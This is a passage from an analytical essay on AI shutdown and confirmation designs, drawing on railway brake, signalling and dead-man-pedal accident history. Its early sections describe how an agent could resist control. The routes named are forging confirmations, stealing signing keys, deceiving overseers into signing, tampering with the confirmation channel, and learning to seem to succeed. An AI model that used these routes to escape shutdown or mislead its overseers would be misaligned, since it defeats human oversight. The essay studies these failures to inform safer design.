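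| Doing what the overseer would want | Block a stop signal that it believes is a mistake | Supply a confirmation that it believes the overseer forgot or the network lost |

The effort and risk of interfering also differ between the designs. Under a stop-unless-confirmed design, an agent must secure a new confirmation every interval, which gives the overseer repeated chances to catch it. The agent can avoid this by stealing the signing key or winning the overseer's lasting trust, and Thornley's third theorem suggests that a patient agent would start working on either one early.

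An agent can secure confirmations in ways the overseer wants, such as by doing good work, answering questions and maintaining the channel. Soares and colleagues similarly note that an agent with a stop button might take extra care to ensure that the programs it creates can be shut down, which might convince its programmers that they don't need to press the button. Whether an agent gains more by behaving well or by only seeming to behave well depends on what the overseer can check. Stop-unless-confirmed removes the agent's incentive to cut the channel, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer.

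The last row of the table describes an agent with good intentions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish between a human who switches a robot off for a reason and a bolt of lightning that does so at random. The robot can learn something about whether its action was good from the human's decision, but not from the lightning. Likewise, in a stop-unless-confirmed design, an agent learns nothing about whether its action was good from a halt caused by a lost message.

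In the earlier invented example, lost messages caused 0.072 false stops a month and the design produced 0.01 × (1 − 0.145) = 0.00855 necessary ones, so nearly nine stops in ten were false. An agent that knew this and wanted only what its overseer wanted would have a reason to forge the missing confirmation, unless a missed stop was more than about eight times as harmful as a false one.

This is less troubling than it looks, because the same example favored stop-unless-confirmed only if a missed stop was more than 16 times as bad as a false halt. An overseer with good reason to adopt the design would therefore want the agent to accept the halts it produces. But the calculation assumes that the agent has no other evidence. An agent that is confident nothing is wrong may conclude that this particular halt is false, just as the confident robot saw no point in waiting. An overseer can reduce the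 ambiguity by sending a signed refusal instead of staying silent, while silence still halts the system. A refusal shows that the overseer decided against letting the agent continue, which is the kind of information that gives the robot a reason to defer in the Off-Switch Game.

One set of experiments has already used something close to a reversed default. To get around the theorems, Thornley proposes training agents that do not rank runs of different lengths against each other. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues tested this in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The button works like a confirmation that the agent can give itself. After training, the agents chose each game length about equally often and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

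Such an agent would have no reason to forge a confirmation to keep running longer. Thorstad objects that the agent would also pass up useful extra time. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent steps on a button. The trained agent picks the short game about half the time, no matter how many coins the longer one offers. In a stop-unless-confirmed design, it might make no effort to obtain confirmations that its overseer would gladly give, so a separate program would have to request them.

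### Agents that want to be stopped

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, then making shutdown hard to reach. The shutdown button might be in a safe that only a skilled hacker could break into. An AI that can't hack would work for people in exchange for access. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of attacking anyone.

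*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this into two nested sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running software. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would let the AI break out of it. A shutdown button is just outside the inner sandbox, and both are inside an outer sandbox made as strong as possible. If the worry is that the AI will gain unrestricted internet access, for example, visiting a particular public website could shut it down.

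Under stop-on-signal, an agent like this may try to alarm its overseers into shutting it down, which is the danger that Soares and colleagues described. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people who notice such an attempt can let the AI shut down. Under stop-unless-confirmed, the agent can stop more easily, because it only has to block the confirmations. If it can do so from the start, it will halt before doing any useful work. If the confirmation channel is at first just beyond its reach, the agent will halt once it becomes able to tamper with the channel, as it would on gaining other dangerous abilities. Pairing such an agent with stop-unless-confirmed is attractive for this reason, though neither paper considers it.

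Training an AI to press a shutdown button would fail badly if it produced the wrong goal. Goldstein and Robinson note that the AI might come to value pressing the button and disconnect it so that it could keep pressing. An AI that expects people to restart it might also set up defenses before it stops. Conitzer adds that operators may respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, until the AI becomes dangerous before it can escape it.

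Conitzer's informal proof of safety needs strong assumptions. It assumes that AI systems gain a lesser ability, sufficient to open the inner sandbox, before they gain any dangerous one; that developers test an AI at that intermediate level; that the AI presses the button at once; and that the developers then stop building stronger systems.

### Learning to avoid or seek interruption

An agent can acquire these incentives without reasoning about buttons. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that occasionally acts at random while a human sometimes stops it for safety. If the robot happens to block the way to the stop button, nobody can interrupt it, so it works for longer, earns more reward and becomes more likely to block the way again.

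Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced this problem in 2016 and offered a partial solution. In Q-learning, a common method, the program estimates how much future reward each action will lead to. As Riedl and Harrison summarize the solution, rewards that come after an interruption do not change the program's estimates for its earlier actions, so it never learns that being interrupted reduces its reward. This works only if the programmer adjusts one setting slowly enough, and finding the right pace takes trial and error.

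Designers could also give the robot extra reward to make up for lost time, but too much would teach it to seek interruptions. Riedl and Harrison propose that the button instead switch the robot's inputs and outputs to a simulation, where the robot continues to earn reward while a human steers the real machine to safety. The simulation has to be accurate, because the robot may learn to get itself interrupted if the task is easier there.

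With stop-unless-confirmed, a learner that accidentally blocks the channel gets a shorter run and less reward, so it learns not to block it again. But if it stumbles on something that wins confirmations, it learns to repeat it, whether or not the overseer was right to confirm. Goldstein and Robinson recount a case of this kind involving human judgments, in which an AI being trained to pick up a simulated ball learned to hover its hand in front of the ball so that it seemed to be holding it.

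Orseau and Armstrong's correction might also work when a missing confirmation causes the interruption, because the correction concerns only what the program learns afterwards. But it would not stop the program from learning what pleases the overseer if the overseer's approval also affects the program's reward in other ways. Riedl and Harrison's account and experiments do not cover that case.

### Giving stop commands absolute priority

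Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, try to remove the incentive to interfere by ranking obedience above everything else. With ordinary utilities, an agent that loses a million points for evading shutdown will still evade it to complete a task worth two million. Benavoli and colleagues instead use lexicographic utilities, which work like alphabetical order. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading a stop.

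The agent must also avoid stopping when nobody wants it to. Benavoli and colleagues show that this is impossible if the value of shutting down is a fixed amount added to the value of the task. The value of shutting down has to depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is best after "shut down" and staying on is best after "don't shut down". They acknowledge that this simple rule is hard to learn from the examples of human preferences that developers use in training.

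For stop-unless-confirmed, the corresponding rule would be never to run without a genuine confirmation. But the agent can rarely be certain that nobody has stolen the key or misled the overseer. If avoiding unauthorized running has absolute priority, even a one-in-a-billion doubt outweighs the whole task, so the agent should always halt. The rule could instead require only a valid and recent signature, but then the agent could satisfy it by deceiving its overseer into signing.

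## Why train brakes, railway signals and chemical plants stop by default

Engineers had to choose between stop-on-signal and stop-unless-confirmed designs long before anyone worried about machines with their own aims. On the trains of the 1870s, couplings snapped, pipes leaked and people made mistakes. Because of these ordinary failures, railways gradually adopted brakes that come on when something breaks.

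### Two kinds of train brake

With a continuous brake, a pipe runs the length of the train so that the driver can brake every carriage at once. In the simple vacuum brake, a steam jet on the engine, called an ejector, sucked air out of the pipe when the driver wanted to stop, and the vacuum pulled the brakes on. In the earliest air brakes, the engine instead pumped compressed air into the pipe to apply the brakes. Both were stop-on-signal designs, with the vacuum or the pressure as the signal, so a broken pipe left the driver unable to brake the carriages behind the break.

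In an automatic brake, vacuum or pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off rather than applying them, and losing it puts them on. In the air version, each carriage has a tank that fills from the pipe. When the pressure in the pipe drops, a valve lets the tank's air push the brakes against the wheels, so a carriage that breaks away stops itself. But the engine has to work to keep the brakes off. Railway Wonders of the World explains that on vacuum-braked trains, air leaked in through the hose couplings and had to be continuously extracted while the train was running.

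The Board of Trade, which oversaw railway safety in Britain, spent years urging companies to adopt automatic brakes. Railway directors responded in Parliament in 1879, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Hick said that the automatic brakes he knew were very unreliable and would someday cause an accident. He preferred machinery that depended on the watchful eye of a careful man. Another director complained that releasing a brake was a different matter from applying it. A third, Makins, said automatic brakes would cost his railway £75,000 to £80,000, plus several thousand pounds a year for maintenance.

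Arthur Peel, who supported the change, wanted a brake that would alert the man in charge as soon as it stopped working properly. This is a strong argument for stopping by default in general, because a fault in a stop-on-signal channel can go unnoticed until someone needs the channel. Suppose the wire to a stop button breaks once every ten years on average, and someone tests the button once a year. A break goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the button is dead about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to about 0.4%. If the wire instead carries the current that keeps the machine running, a break stops the machine at once, which means one false stop every ten years on average.

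### The Armagh accident

On June 12, 1889, an excursion train carrying Sunday school children and others stalled near the top of a long slope outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. It had 15 vehicles and a simple vacuum brake. According to the Board of Trade's official inquiry, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, Elliott, the railway clerk in charge, decided to take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten.

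Dividing the train also divided the brake pipe, which left the rear ten vehicles with no continuous brake. Only a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones behind the wheels held them on the slope. When the driver tried to start the front portion, it rolled back slightly and bumped the rear portion, which crushed the stones and ran away down the hill. The rear portion had run a mile and a half and was going about 40 miles an hour when it hit the next passenger train coming up. The accident killed 80 people and injured about 260.

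Major-General Hutchinson, who led the inquiry, repeated the maneuver with a similar train and found that the hand brake alone could hold ten vehicles against the same bump. He concluded that the guard had not applied it fully or that a passenger had meddled with it. With the simple vacuum brake, everyone's safety had depended on one person applying the hand brake correctly. Hutchinson wrote that with an automatic brake, dividing the train would have left the brakes on or applied them at once, and the accident would almost certainly not have happened. The collision nearly caused a further disaster when it tore the engine off the other train, which disabled that train's vacuum brake too. Its crew had to stop the two runaway portions by hand.

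Hutchinson was not neutral, since his department had been campaigning for automatic brakes for years and he had recommended one to this same company after a collision in 1878. But his conclusion follows from how the two brakes work, not from statistics or testimony. According to Hansard, the government told Parliament in July 1889 that the company still had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements.

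Within three months, Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which empowered the Board of Trade to order continuous brakes on all passenger trains and required the brakes to come on by themselves if anything interrupted their action along the train. But in September 1893, according to Hansard, several Highland Railway trains still had no automatic brakes, and the Board had extended the company's deadline. Serious British accidents caused by weak braking later became rare. The law brought in continuous brakes and automatic action together, so it is unclear from this record how much each contributed.

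### Signals that need current to show clear

Railway operators also need to know whether the line ahead is empty. William Robinson, the American engineer who invented the track circuit, first used an open circuit. An arriving train completed the circuit, and the current set a signal to danger. If a wire broke or the battery ran down, the signal stayed clear even when a train was in the section.

In 1872 Robinson patented the closed circuit that replaced it. A battery at one end of a section sends a current along one rail, through an electrical switch called a relay at the other end, and back along the other rail. The signal can show clear as long as the relay receives current, which is in effect a continuous confirmation that the section is empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current a shortcut, so the relay loses power and the signal goes to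 danger. A broken wire or a dead battery has the same effect.

False stops can lead people to defeat this protection. In March 1938 a faulty signal at Waterloo station on the London Underground kept showing danger when the line was clear. The fault itself caused only long delays in the morning rush, because each driver had to wait a minute and then creep forward. The usual technician was unavailable, so the railway called in another, who did not know the layout and had no wiring diagram. His hurried temporary repair, meant to end the delays, led one train to run into the back of another, slightly injuring twelve people.

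A closed circuit can also fail dangerously if current reaches the relay by the wrong route. Near Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a loose wire bypassed the contacts that should have cut the current. Because of this false confirmation, a signal showed green with a train standing ahead of it, and the resulting collision killed 35 people. One precaution is to have each switch break both the outgoing and the returning wire, so that a false green requires two stray connections.

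Before track circuits were widespread, crews had to protect a stalled train themselves with small explosive charges called detonators. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, as Perez reports, the rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. He left one detonator at a quarter of a mile, another at half a mile and three more at the end. The rule that silence counted as a danger signal applied only after a driver had run over a detonator. If the guard never placed them, the next driver heard nothing and carried on.

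Armagh shows how easily that could happen. According to the Board of Trade, the company's rules required a guard to go back 1,200 yards immediately. But the rear guard was still wedging the wheels. Elliott had set off with detonators himself, but had not passed the last carriage when it began to move.

As trains became faster, guards no longer had time to walk the longer distances required, and telephones, radio and the track circuit took over. Modern crews can clip a wire across the two rails. According to Perez, this makes the system treat the section as occupied, and the nearby signals then go to danger without anyone making a decision. The crew doesn't need to get a message to the next driver, because the wire interrupts the current that lets the driver proceed.

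### Chemical plants and radio-controlled machines

Chemical plants have sensors, controllers and valves that automatically shut down the process when a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit. In the usual design, called de-energize-to-trip, an electric current holds each shutdown valve in its running position against a spring. The controller stops the process by cutting the current, which lets the spring move the valve. A broken wire or a power failure also cuts the current, so the process stops then too.

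Perez calls this design the dominant practice in the industry, but IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, does not require it. Technical standards for process plants specify what a shutdown system must detect, how it must respond and how reliably it must work. Designers may meet those requirements with a different design.

That freedom matters when a false stop would be dangerous. For example, some fire protection systems flood a room with carbon dioxide, which can suffocate anyone inside, so a broken wire that released the gas could kill someone. Designers therefore often use the opposite arrangement, energize-to-trip, in which the system acts only when it receives current. A broken wire would then disable the protection without anyone noticing, so IEC 61511 requires such systems to monitor their wiring and have backup power. One way to monitor a wire is to pass a current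 through it that is too weak to release the gas. If the current stops, the gas stays contained, but an alarm sounds so that someone can repair the wire.

Radio links fail more often than wires, but stopping is still the safer response to a lost signal for most machines. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, requires a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically when the controller has been unable to command it for a certain time. This time limit serves as the confirmation interval, and the designer sets it by assessing the machine's risks. A crane swinging a load over workers may need a much shorter limit than a slow conveyor belt. The European Union has a similar rule for remote-controlled machinery.

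### When stopping does harm

Railway brakes have traditionally been largely "fail-safe", but Peacock (1968), in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, observed that nobody had ever defined the term precisely. It is hard to define because the safe state depends on what the machine is doing when it stops.

In some chemical plants, a reaction gives off heat inside a vessel while a pump circulates cooling water. If someone cuts all the power, the pump stops but the reaction continues. The mixture gets hotter, the heat speeds up the reaction, and the rising pressure may burst the vessel. Engineers therefore choose a default for each part separately, because some parts have to keep working during a safe shutdown. When the power fails, one spring can close the valve that feeds in chemicals while another opens the valve that lets in cooling water, and the pump can run on backup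 power.

The sequence of steps in a shutdown also matters, and so does who orders it. For machines, IEC 60204-1 distinguishes an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, after which the power is cut. As Perez recounts, US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns of hazardous processes to "qualified operators". After a refinery fire in Richmond, California, in 2012, the state gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, but allowed only the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one.

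The safest place for a train to stop may be the next station. On current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the alarm only alerts the driver, who can carry on to a platform where people can get out. This also limits the harm from misuse, which is common. One operator counted 219 malicious activations in 2018.

Delaying the stop creates a different problem if nobody tells the passengers that their alarm has worked. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Something similar happened at Clapham Common station in 2023, when about 100 people left a train that was partly in a tunnel. Perez points out that the alarms worked as designed both times.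 An overseer of an AI system might also take drastic action, such as cutting the power to a whole building, if they could not tell an orderly wind-down from a failure to stop.

Regulators can build the same kind of delay into an order. The United States order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 took effect immediately but allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing.

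### When a stop wears off

A system can also halt safely and then start moving again. The train that destroyed the center of Lac-Mégantic in 2013 had an automatic brake, but the engineer had released it. According to a laboratory report by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the engineer left the train on hand brakes and the locomotives' independent brake. The independent brake needed compressed air to stay on, so the engineer left the lead locomotive running to supply it. Like the brakes that Parliament had rejected in 1889, it worked only while something kept supplying pressure.

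After the fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut down the engine, and the air began to leak away. The train looked safely parked until it started to roll about 59 minutes after the shutdown. The design of the brake was not the only cause. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014) notes that the investigators identified 18 contributing factors, and enough hand brakes would have held the train without any air.

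An automatic brake can also wear off, because the air that each vehicle stores to apply its brakes eventually leaks out. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Insufficient Brakes Applied to Cars Placed in a Siding* describes a case near Hanlon, Alberta, in January 2012. A crew left some coal cars with their air brakes on but only one hand brake set, instead of the required two. When the air leaked out, the cars rolled away, and the resulting collision seriously injured a railway worker. The railway then doubled the number of hand brakes it required on that line and installed devices at the siding to derail runaway cars before they reached the main track.

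The stop needed at Armagh was much shorter. Hutchinson estimated that the engine would have taken at least ten minutes to deliver the front carriages and return. An automatic brake suits a wait of that length, but a train parked overnight needs something that holds without stored air. Even hand brakes may fail to hold a train if they are defective. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Defective brakes, inadequate inspections led to freight train runaway in northern Quebec* (2013) describes an iron ore train whose engineer stopped it with the emergency brakes, secured it with hand brakes and waited for help, but it began to move again an hour later.

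Software can also undo a halt. Many data centers run programs that automatically restart any job that crashes, which is useful for a web server but dangerous for an agent that stopped because its permission had expired. If an overseer suspends an agent's account for an hour, the agent may regain access when the hour is up, even if nobody has investigated. For a stop to last, the system must stay off until someone deliberately turns it back on.

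### Faults are not opponents

These designs work because accidents are much more likely to remove a signal than to create one. If a track circuit's wire breaks anywhere, its battery runs down or its power supply fails, the relay loses its current. A false green requires a stray wire to touch the right contact and bypass the switches that should cut the current. This occasionally happens, as it did at Clapham Junction, but it is rare enough that engineers can accept many harmless failures in exchange for few dangerous ones.

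An opponent can look for the one connection that produces a false green signal. Nothing about the pressure in a brake pipe or the current in a rail shows who supplied it. Anyone who can keep the pipe pressurized can hold the brakes off, whatever the driver does. Requiring two stray wires instead of one to produce a false green helps greatly when faults are independent, but someone who knows the circuit can attach both. An AI agent with access to the channel that carries its confirmations could likewise keep itself running, so those confirmations need signatures or some other feature that the agent cannot reproduce.

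Triton, malicious software found in a Saudi plant, accidentally made some of the safety controllers enter what the security company FireEye, quoted by Perez, called "a failed safe state", and the resulting shutdown exposed it. Stopping by default would not have caught an attacker who kept the controllers running normally while disabling their response to danger.

Stopping by default also makes it easier for a saboteur to halt a system. A wire across two rails stops trains whether a crew member or a vandal put it there, and people have also halted trains by forging radio stop signals. A competitor or disgruntled employee could shut down a valuable AI system by cutting its confirmation channel, without breaking any cryptography.

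The engineering record is still a good guide to the ordinary failures that AI systems share with trains and chemical plants, such as a crashed monitoring program, a lost network connection or an overseer who falls ill. It also suggests giving each permission its own default. If confirmations stop arriving while an agent is moving customer records between databases, the surrounding software could immediately block new transfers and outgoing messages but let a separate, simpler program finish or reverse the transfer in progress. That program serves the same purpose as the cooling pump, so it has to keep working after the agent loses permission to run, and the agent must not be able to control it.

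## Accident inquiries into defeated dead-man pedals and vigilance devices

A train driver who must hold down a pedal for a whole shift has a good reason to use something else to hold it down. Accident inquiries have recorded many drivers who did so, and others whose bodies kept the pedal down after they lost consciousness. The inquiries cover both dead-man devices, which are pedals or handles the driver must hold, and vigilance devices, which require the driver to respond repeatedly and brake the train if no new response comes.

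### From the held pedal to the alerter

On Canadian freight locomotives of the 1980s, releasing the dead-man pedal sounded a whistle, and the brakes came on six seconds later unless the engineer pressed the pedal again. Because the pedal responded only to pressure, it could detect an engineer's collapse only if his foot slid off, and a heavy object could hold it down. On Sydney's Tangara trains, the emergency brakes came on if the driver either released the pedal or pressed it too hard. This made a heavy weight less useful, but a stick of the right length could still hold the pedal in its middle position.

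The German Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung* or "safety driving circuit", requires movement as well as pressure. In the version common in Europe, the driver must hold down a pedal or button and briefly release it every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't release it, a light comes on, an alarm sounds for a few seconds, and shortly afterwards the train stops. A brick left on the pedal or the leg of an unconscious driver therefore can't keep the train running. Another version also takes account of distance, since a train going 100 km/h covers more than 800 meters in 30 seconds.

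But drivers can come to respond to a regular rhythm automatically. In East Germany, several drivers fell asleep and had serious accidents while the pedal somehow kept receiving its signal. The railway there introduced Sifa 86, a version that lit a lamp at random times and distances and required the driver to press a button each time. The random lamp works like the nonce in a signed confirmation, because a response prepared in advance won't work.

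Alerters reduce the number of special responses by counting ordinary driving as confirmation. The Canadian National railway (CN) developed one in the 1970s, called the reset safety control. Using any of six train controls or pressing a button resets its timer. The confirmation interval ranges from 20 to 127 seconds, depending on the train's speed. If the timer runs out, a light flashes and a whistle grows louder for about 23 seconds before the brakes go on. The train can therefore run for about 43 to 150 seconds after the engineer's last touch, plus the time it needs to stop. An engineer who is busy driving seldom has to do anything extra, and so has less reason to disable the device. However, moving a control does not show that the engineer has seen the red signal ahead.

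### Hinton, 1986

On February 8, 1986, a CN freight train near Hinton, Alberta, passed a warning signal and then a stop signal, ran onto a single track and hit an oncoming passenger train. The collision killed 23 people and injured 71. *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) found that the signals had worked and that neither train had a mechanical fault. Neither crew had braked, although the trains were in plain view of each other for some seconds.

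The freight train's engineer, Jack Hudson, had slept at most three and a half hours during the layover before the trip. The train then climbed for about an hour and forty minutes at 20 miles an hour, which left the crew with almost nothing to do. Hudson also had high blood pressure and uncontrolled diabetes, and Foisy could not rule out a heart attack or stroke.

The lead locomotive had only a dead-man pedal. Many railway workers testified that engineers habitually held the pedal down with an object, commonly a worn-out brake shoe, sometimes for an entire trip. Engineers did not do this when a supervisor was riding with them. They could also disconnect the pedal by breaking a seal and turning a valve. In 1985, federal inspectors checked the pedals on 5,341 locomotives and found 750 out of action, or about one in seven. On 524, the seal on the valve was broken or missing. By the end of June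 1986, more than four months after the collision, the regulator had still not raised these findings with the railways' operating officers.

CN's managers knew about the problem too. One senior executive testified that the company had tried stricter supervision and set the pedal's tension to the minimum. Lower tension makes the pedal more comfortable, so engineers have less reason to put a weight on it, but it also makes the pedal easier for a limp leg to hold down. British drivers have reported similar discomfort. *Driver-Centred Safety Device*, from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, describes a survey of 950 drivers at one company, whose complaints included the pedal's awkward angle and the excessive force it required. The company redesigned the pedal after testing positions and forces with 20 drivers.

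By 1985, CN had fitted its alerter to 459 of roughly 1,800 locomotives. The second locomotive of Hudson's train had one, but it was no use there because the crew drove from the lead locomotive. CN had an understanding with the engineers' union that locomotives with a more comfortable type of cab would lead, and the second locomotive lacked that cab. Foisy concluded that an alerter in the lead locomotive would have made the train far more likely to stop in time.

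Emergency braking could still have kept the train off the single track until it was about two miles past the warning signal, a distance it covered in two minutes at 60 miles an hour. If Hudson had stopped touching the controls before the warning signal, an alerter with a cycle near the short end of its range would probably have stopped the train in time, even though its brake was weaker than emergency braking.

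Nobody could establish whether Hudson had bypassed his pedal. People who had worked with him said they did not know his habits. The inquiry considered a bypass possible, and more likely because the train had apparently been out of control for a long time. But the evidence might have been much the same if he had fallen asleep with his foot on the pedal.

Another stop-unless-confirmed arrangement, which relied on people rather than machinery, failed on the same train. CN's rules required the conductor, in the rear caboose, to radio the crew at the front before certain signals. The crew had to reply with what the signal showed, and if they didn't, the conductor had to stop the train. The conductor, Wayne Smith, testified that he called repeatedly on two radios and got no answer. He did not apply the emergency brake because he felt that the engineer had the train under control.

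Many other railway workers told the inquiry that they would probably have done the same. Some said emergency braking could derail a train, while others seemed more worried about an angry engineer who would have to explain the delay. CN had also weakened the rule in 1985 by adding "when practicable", although its managers denied that this changed the conductor's duty. The rule treated silence as a reason to stop, but the conductor still had to stop the train himself, and he had social and practical reasons not to.

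The inquiry recommended that dead-man pedals no longer satisfy the federal safety rule, that railways dismiss employees who disabled safety devices, and that the authorities prosecute railways that tolerated the practice. Foisy also urged Canada to adopt systems that brake a train automatically when its crew disobeys a signal, because such systems do not depend on the crew being alert.

### Waterfall, 2003

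On January 31, 2003, a Tangara train carrying 47 passengers left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. It accelerated at full power for about 70 seconds and overturned on a curve at roughly 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found a high probability that an existing medical condition had incapacitated the driver. The pathologist had found that his arteries were severely blocked.

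The driver could keep the train running either by holding the pedal or by twisting and holding a handle. Investigators measured the force needed on the crashed train's pedal and on five others. Engaging a pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but it then stayed down until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kilograms. A driver therefore had to press the pedal deliberately to engage it, but could keep it engaged with roughly half the force.

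Investigators tested whether an unconscious driver could hold the pedal by putting three police volunteers with the dead driver's height and weight into a train simulator and having them act incapacitated. The weight of their legs alone held the pedal if both feet were far enough forward. One foot was enough if their legs were crossed. Knees wedged under the desk or feet caught under a heater above the pedal also held it. A limp hand sometimes kept the handle twisted, but the investigators could not reproduce this reliably. Tests on a moving train confirmed the simulator results.

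The NSW Ministry of Transport concluded that anyone weighing more than 110 kilograms could hold the pedal down in this way. The driver weighed about 118 kilograms, so it was "probable" that his legs had kept the brakes off. This is strong evidence that the pedal could be held down this way but weaker evidence that the driver's legs did so, because the crash threw him from the train and its data recorders had never been switched on.

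The widely repeated figure that 44% of Sydney's train drivers have legs heavy enough to hold the pedal comes from a 2010 conference paper by Matthew Squair and Suresh Panicker. It is hard to reconcile with the simulator result, because a workforce in which 44% of people weigh more than 110 kilograms would be extraordinarily heavy. The figure may be based on a lower threshold for leg weight or on different seating positions. The 110-kilogram threshold has clearer experimental support.

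State Rail, the operator, had known about the problem for more than 14 years. In November 1988, one of its instructors reported that leg weight alone could keep the pedal engaged on a moving train if both feet were placed well forward. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce this, but accepted in 1991 that a driver heavier than 115 kilograms could theoretically do it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau also warned in a report on an earlier accident that the weight of a lower leg could hold some pedals down.

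WSWS (2003), a socialist news site, reported testimony from an expert named Anderson, who said he had raised the danger in 1994 and 1999 and recommended a vigilance device. He said a rail steering committee dismissed his proposal, insisting that the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot loose. The simulator alone could not have tested that belief, so the tests on a moving train mattered.

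Routine checks did not reveal the weakness. Drivers tested the pedal's basic operation every day, and every 90 days a maintenance worker pressed it until an indicator light came on. State Rail had no procedure for measuring the minimum force needed to keep the pedal engaged. After the accident, the pedal and handle from the wrecked train passed their functional tests. They worked as specified, but the specification did not cover a heavy, limp leg resting on the pedal.

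Drivers of these trains also commonly bypassed the dead-man controls on purpose. Some drivers described colleagues wedging the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal. Investigators found matching wear marks in the rear car of the wrecked train and in all 29 other cars they sampled. In eight of those, someone had stuck a gum-like substance under the desk, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Other accounts described drivers using elastic bands and bags to hold the handle. But the NSW Ministry of Transport found no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had ever done any of this.

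The Tangara had no vigilance device. A study for the official commission of inquiry concluded that the kind already fitted to some other Sydney trains, which adjusted its timing to the train's speed and the driver's actions, would have slowed the train enough to prevent the accident. Simpler devices took at least 60 seconds to go through their warnings and apply the brakes, which would have left very little time at Waterfall. The NSW Ministry of Transport cautioned that on other stretches of track, a train could reach a dangerous speed before even the fastest device acted. ATSB had suggested before the accident that vigilance devices might be less effective in dense city traffic, where drivers have more to do and trains run close together.

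The guard at the back could have applied the emergency brake but, like the conductor at Hinton, did not. Trains often exceeded the speed limit on that stretch, so the speed may not have seemed unusual. Nobody had trained him to recognize a runaway train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver about anything.

Rail Express' *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety* (2004) reports that Peter McInerney, who led the commission of inquiry, blamed a series of failures in how State Rail managed safety. According to Railway Gazette, RailCorp, which ran the trains by then, dismissed two senior managers after he published his interim report. Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) includes an arrangement combining a dead-man device, a vigilance device and a train stop, which is trackside equipment that brakes a train passing a red signal.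 The train cannot start unless the system is working. With this combination, a weight on the pedal or an absentminded press of a button would not be enough to take a train through a red signal.

### Drivers who respond without paying attention

On November 9, 2016, a tram approaching Sandilands in Croydon, south London, entered a curve with a 20 km/h limit at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven passengers. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness for a time, possibly by falling briefly asleep. The tram's dead-man device did not prevent the accident, because a person can doze for a few seconds without letting go of a control. The operator later installed cameras that detect signs of drowsiness, and equipment that brakes trams automatically if they approach certain curves too fast.

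Vigilance devices can fail to detect that a driver is fatigued and inattentive. ATSB (2024) investigated an accident in which an Australian freight train driver was fatigued and not attending to the signals. The train's vigilance system did not detect this, which ATSB described as consistent with the known limitations of such systems. The driver evidently met the device's requirements without watching the track. Laboratory studies have also found that drowsy people can keep answering prompts.

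On August 2, 2024, a freight train passed two stop signals at Kereone, New Zealand, near a maintenance vehicle that had just moved onto a side track. According to the Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Freight train MR1 Signal passed at danger and near miss with HRV* (2026), the engineer had been texting on a personal phone while driving and missed the radio conversation about the vehicle. The engineer had checked the day's traffic information, expected to meet no other traffic, and read the signals as permission to proceed. The engineer was awake, and someone who is driving, texting and listening to music can still press a vigilance button every minute. The Commission instead pointed to engineering controls that protect people from such errors, which the railway had not fully adopted.

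A safety device can also fail because it was programmed with the wrong setting, even if nobody gives a false confirmation. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Uncontrolled movement, collision and derailment* (2018) describes a train that rolled out of a siding at Estevan, Saskatchewan, in 2016 while its engineer was outside inspecting a passing train. The locomotive had a modern reset safety control with an added function to stop a parked train from rolling away. The manufacturer specified that this function should activate at 0.5 miles an hour, but the factory had programmed it to activate at 2.5. The train averaged 0.8 miles an hour, too slow to activate it. After about a minute the engineer noticed, climbed aboard and braked, but the train still hit a freight car. Nobody was hurt.

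### Four ways these devices fail

The cases in which a device accepted a confirmation it should not have counted differ in where that confirmation came from, and so in what would have prevented it:

| Failure | Source of the false confirmation | Examples | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate bypass | A weight or wedge that the driver puts in place | Weighted pedals in Canada, flagsticks in Sydney | Require the driver to release and press the pedal again; make it more comfortable |
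| Passive defeat | The body of an unconscious or sleeping driver | Waterfall, probably; Sandilands, possibly | Require movement, or monitor the driver's eyes |
| Reflex response | A real response, given with little attention | East German drivers who fell asleep | Make the prompts unpredictable; brake automatically at red signals |
| Tolerance by managers | Any of these, left uncorrected for years | CN, State Rail | Give an outside body the inspection results and the power to act on them |

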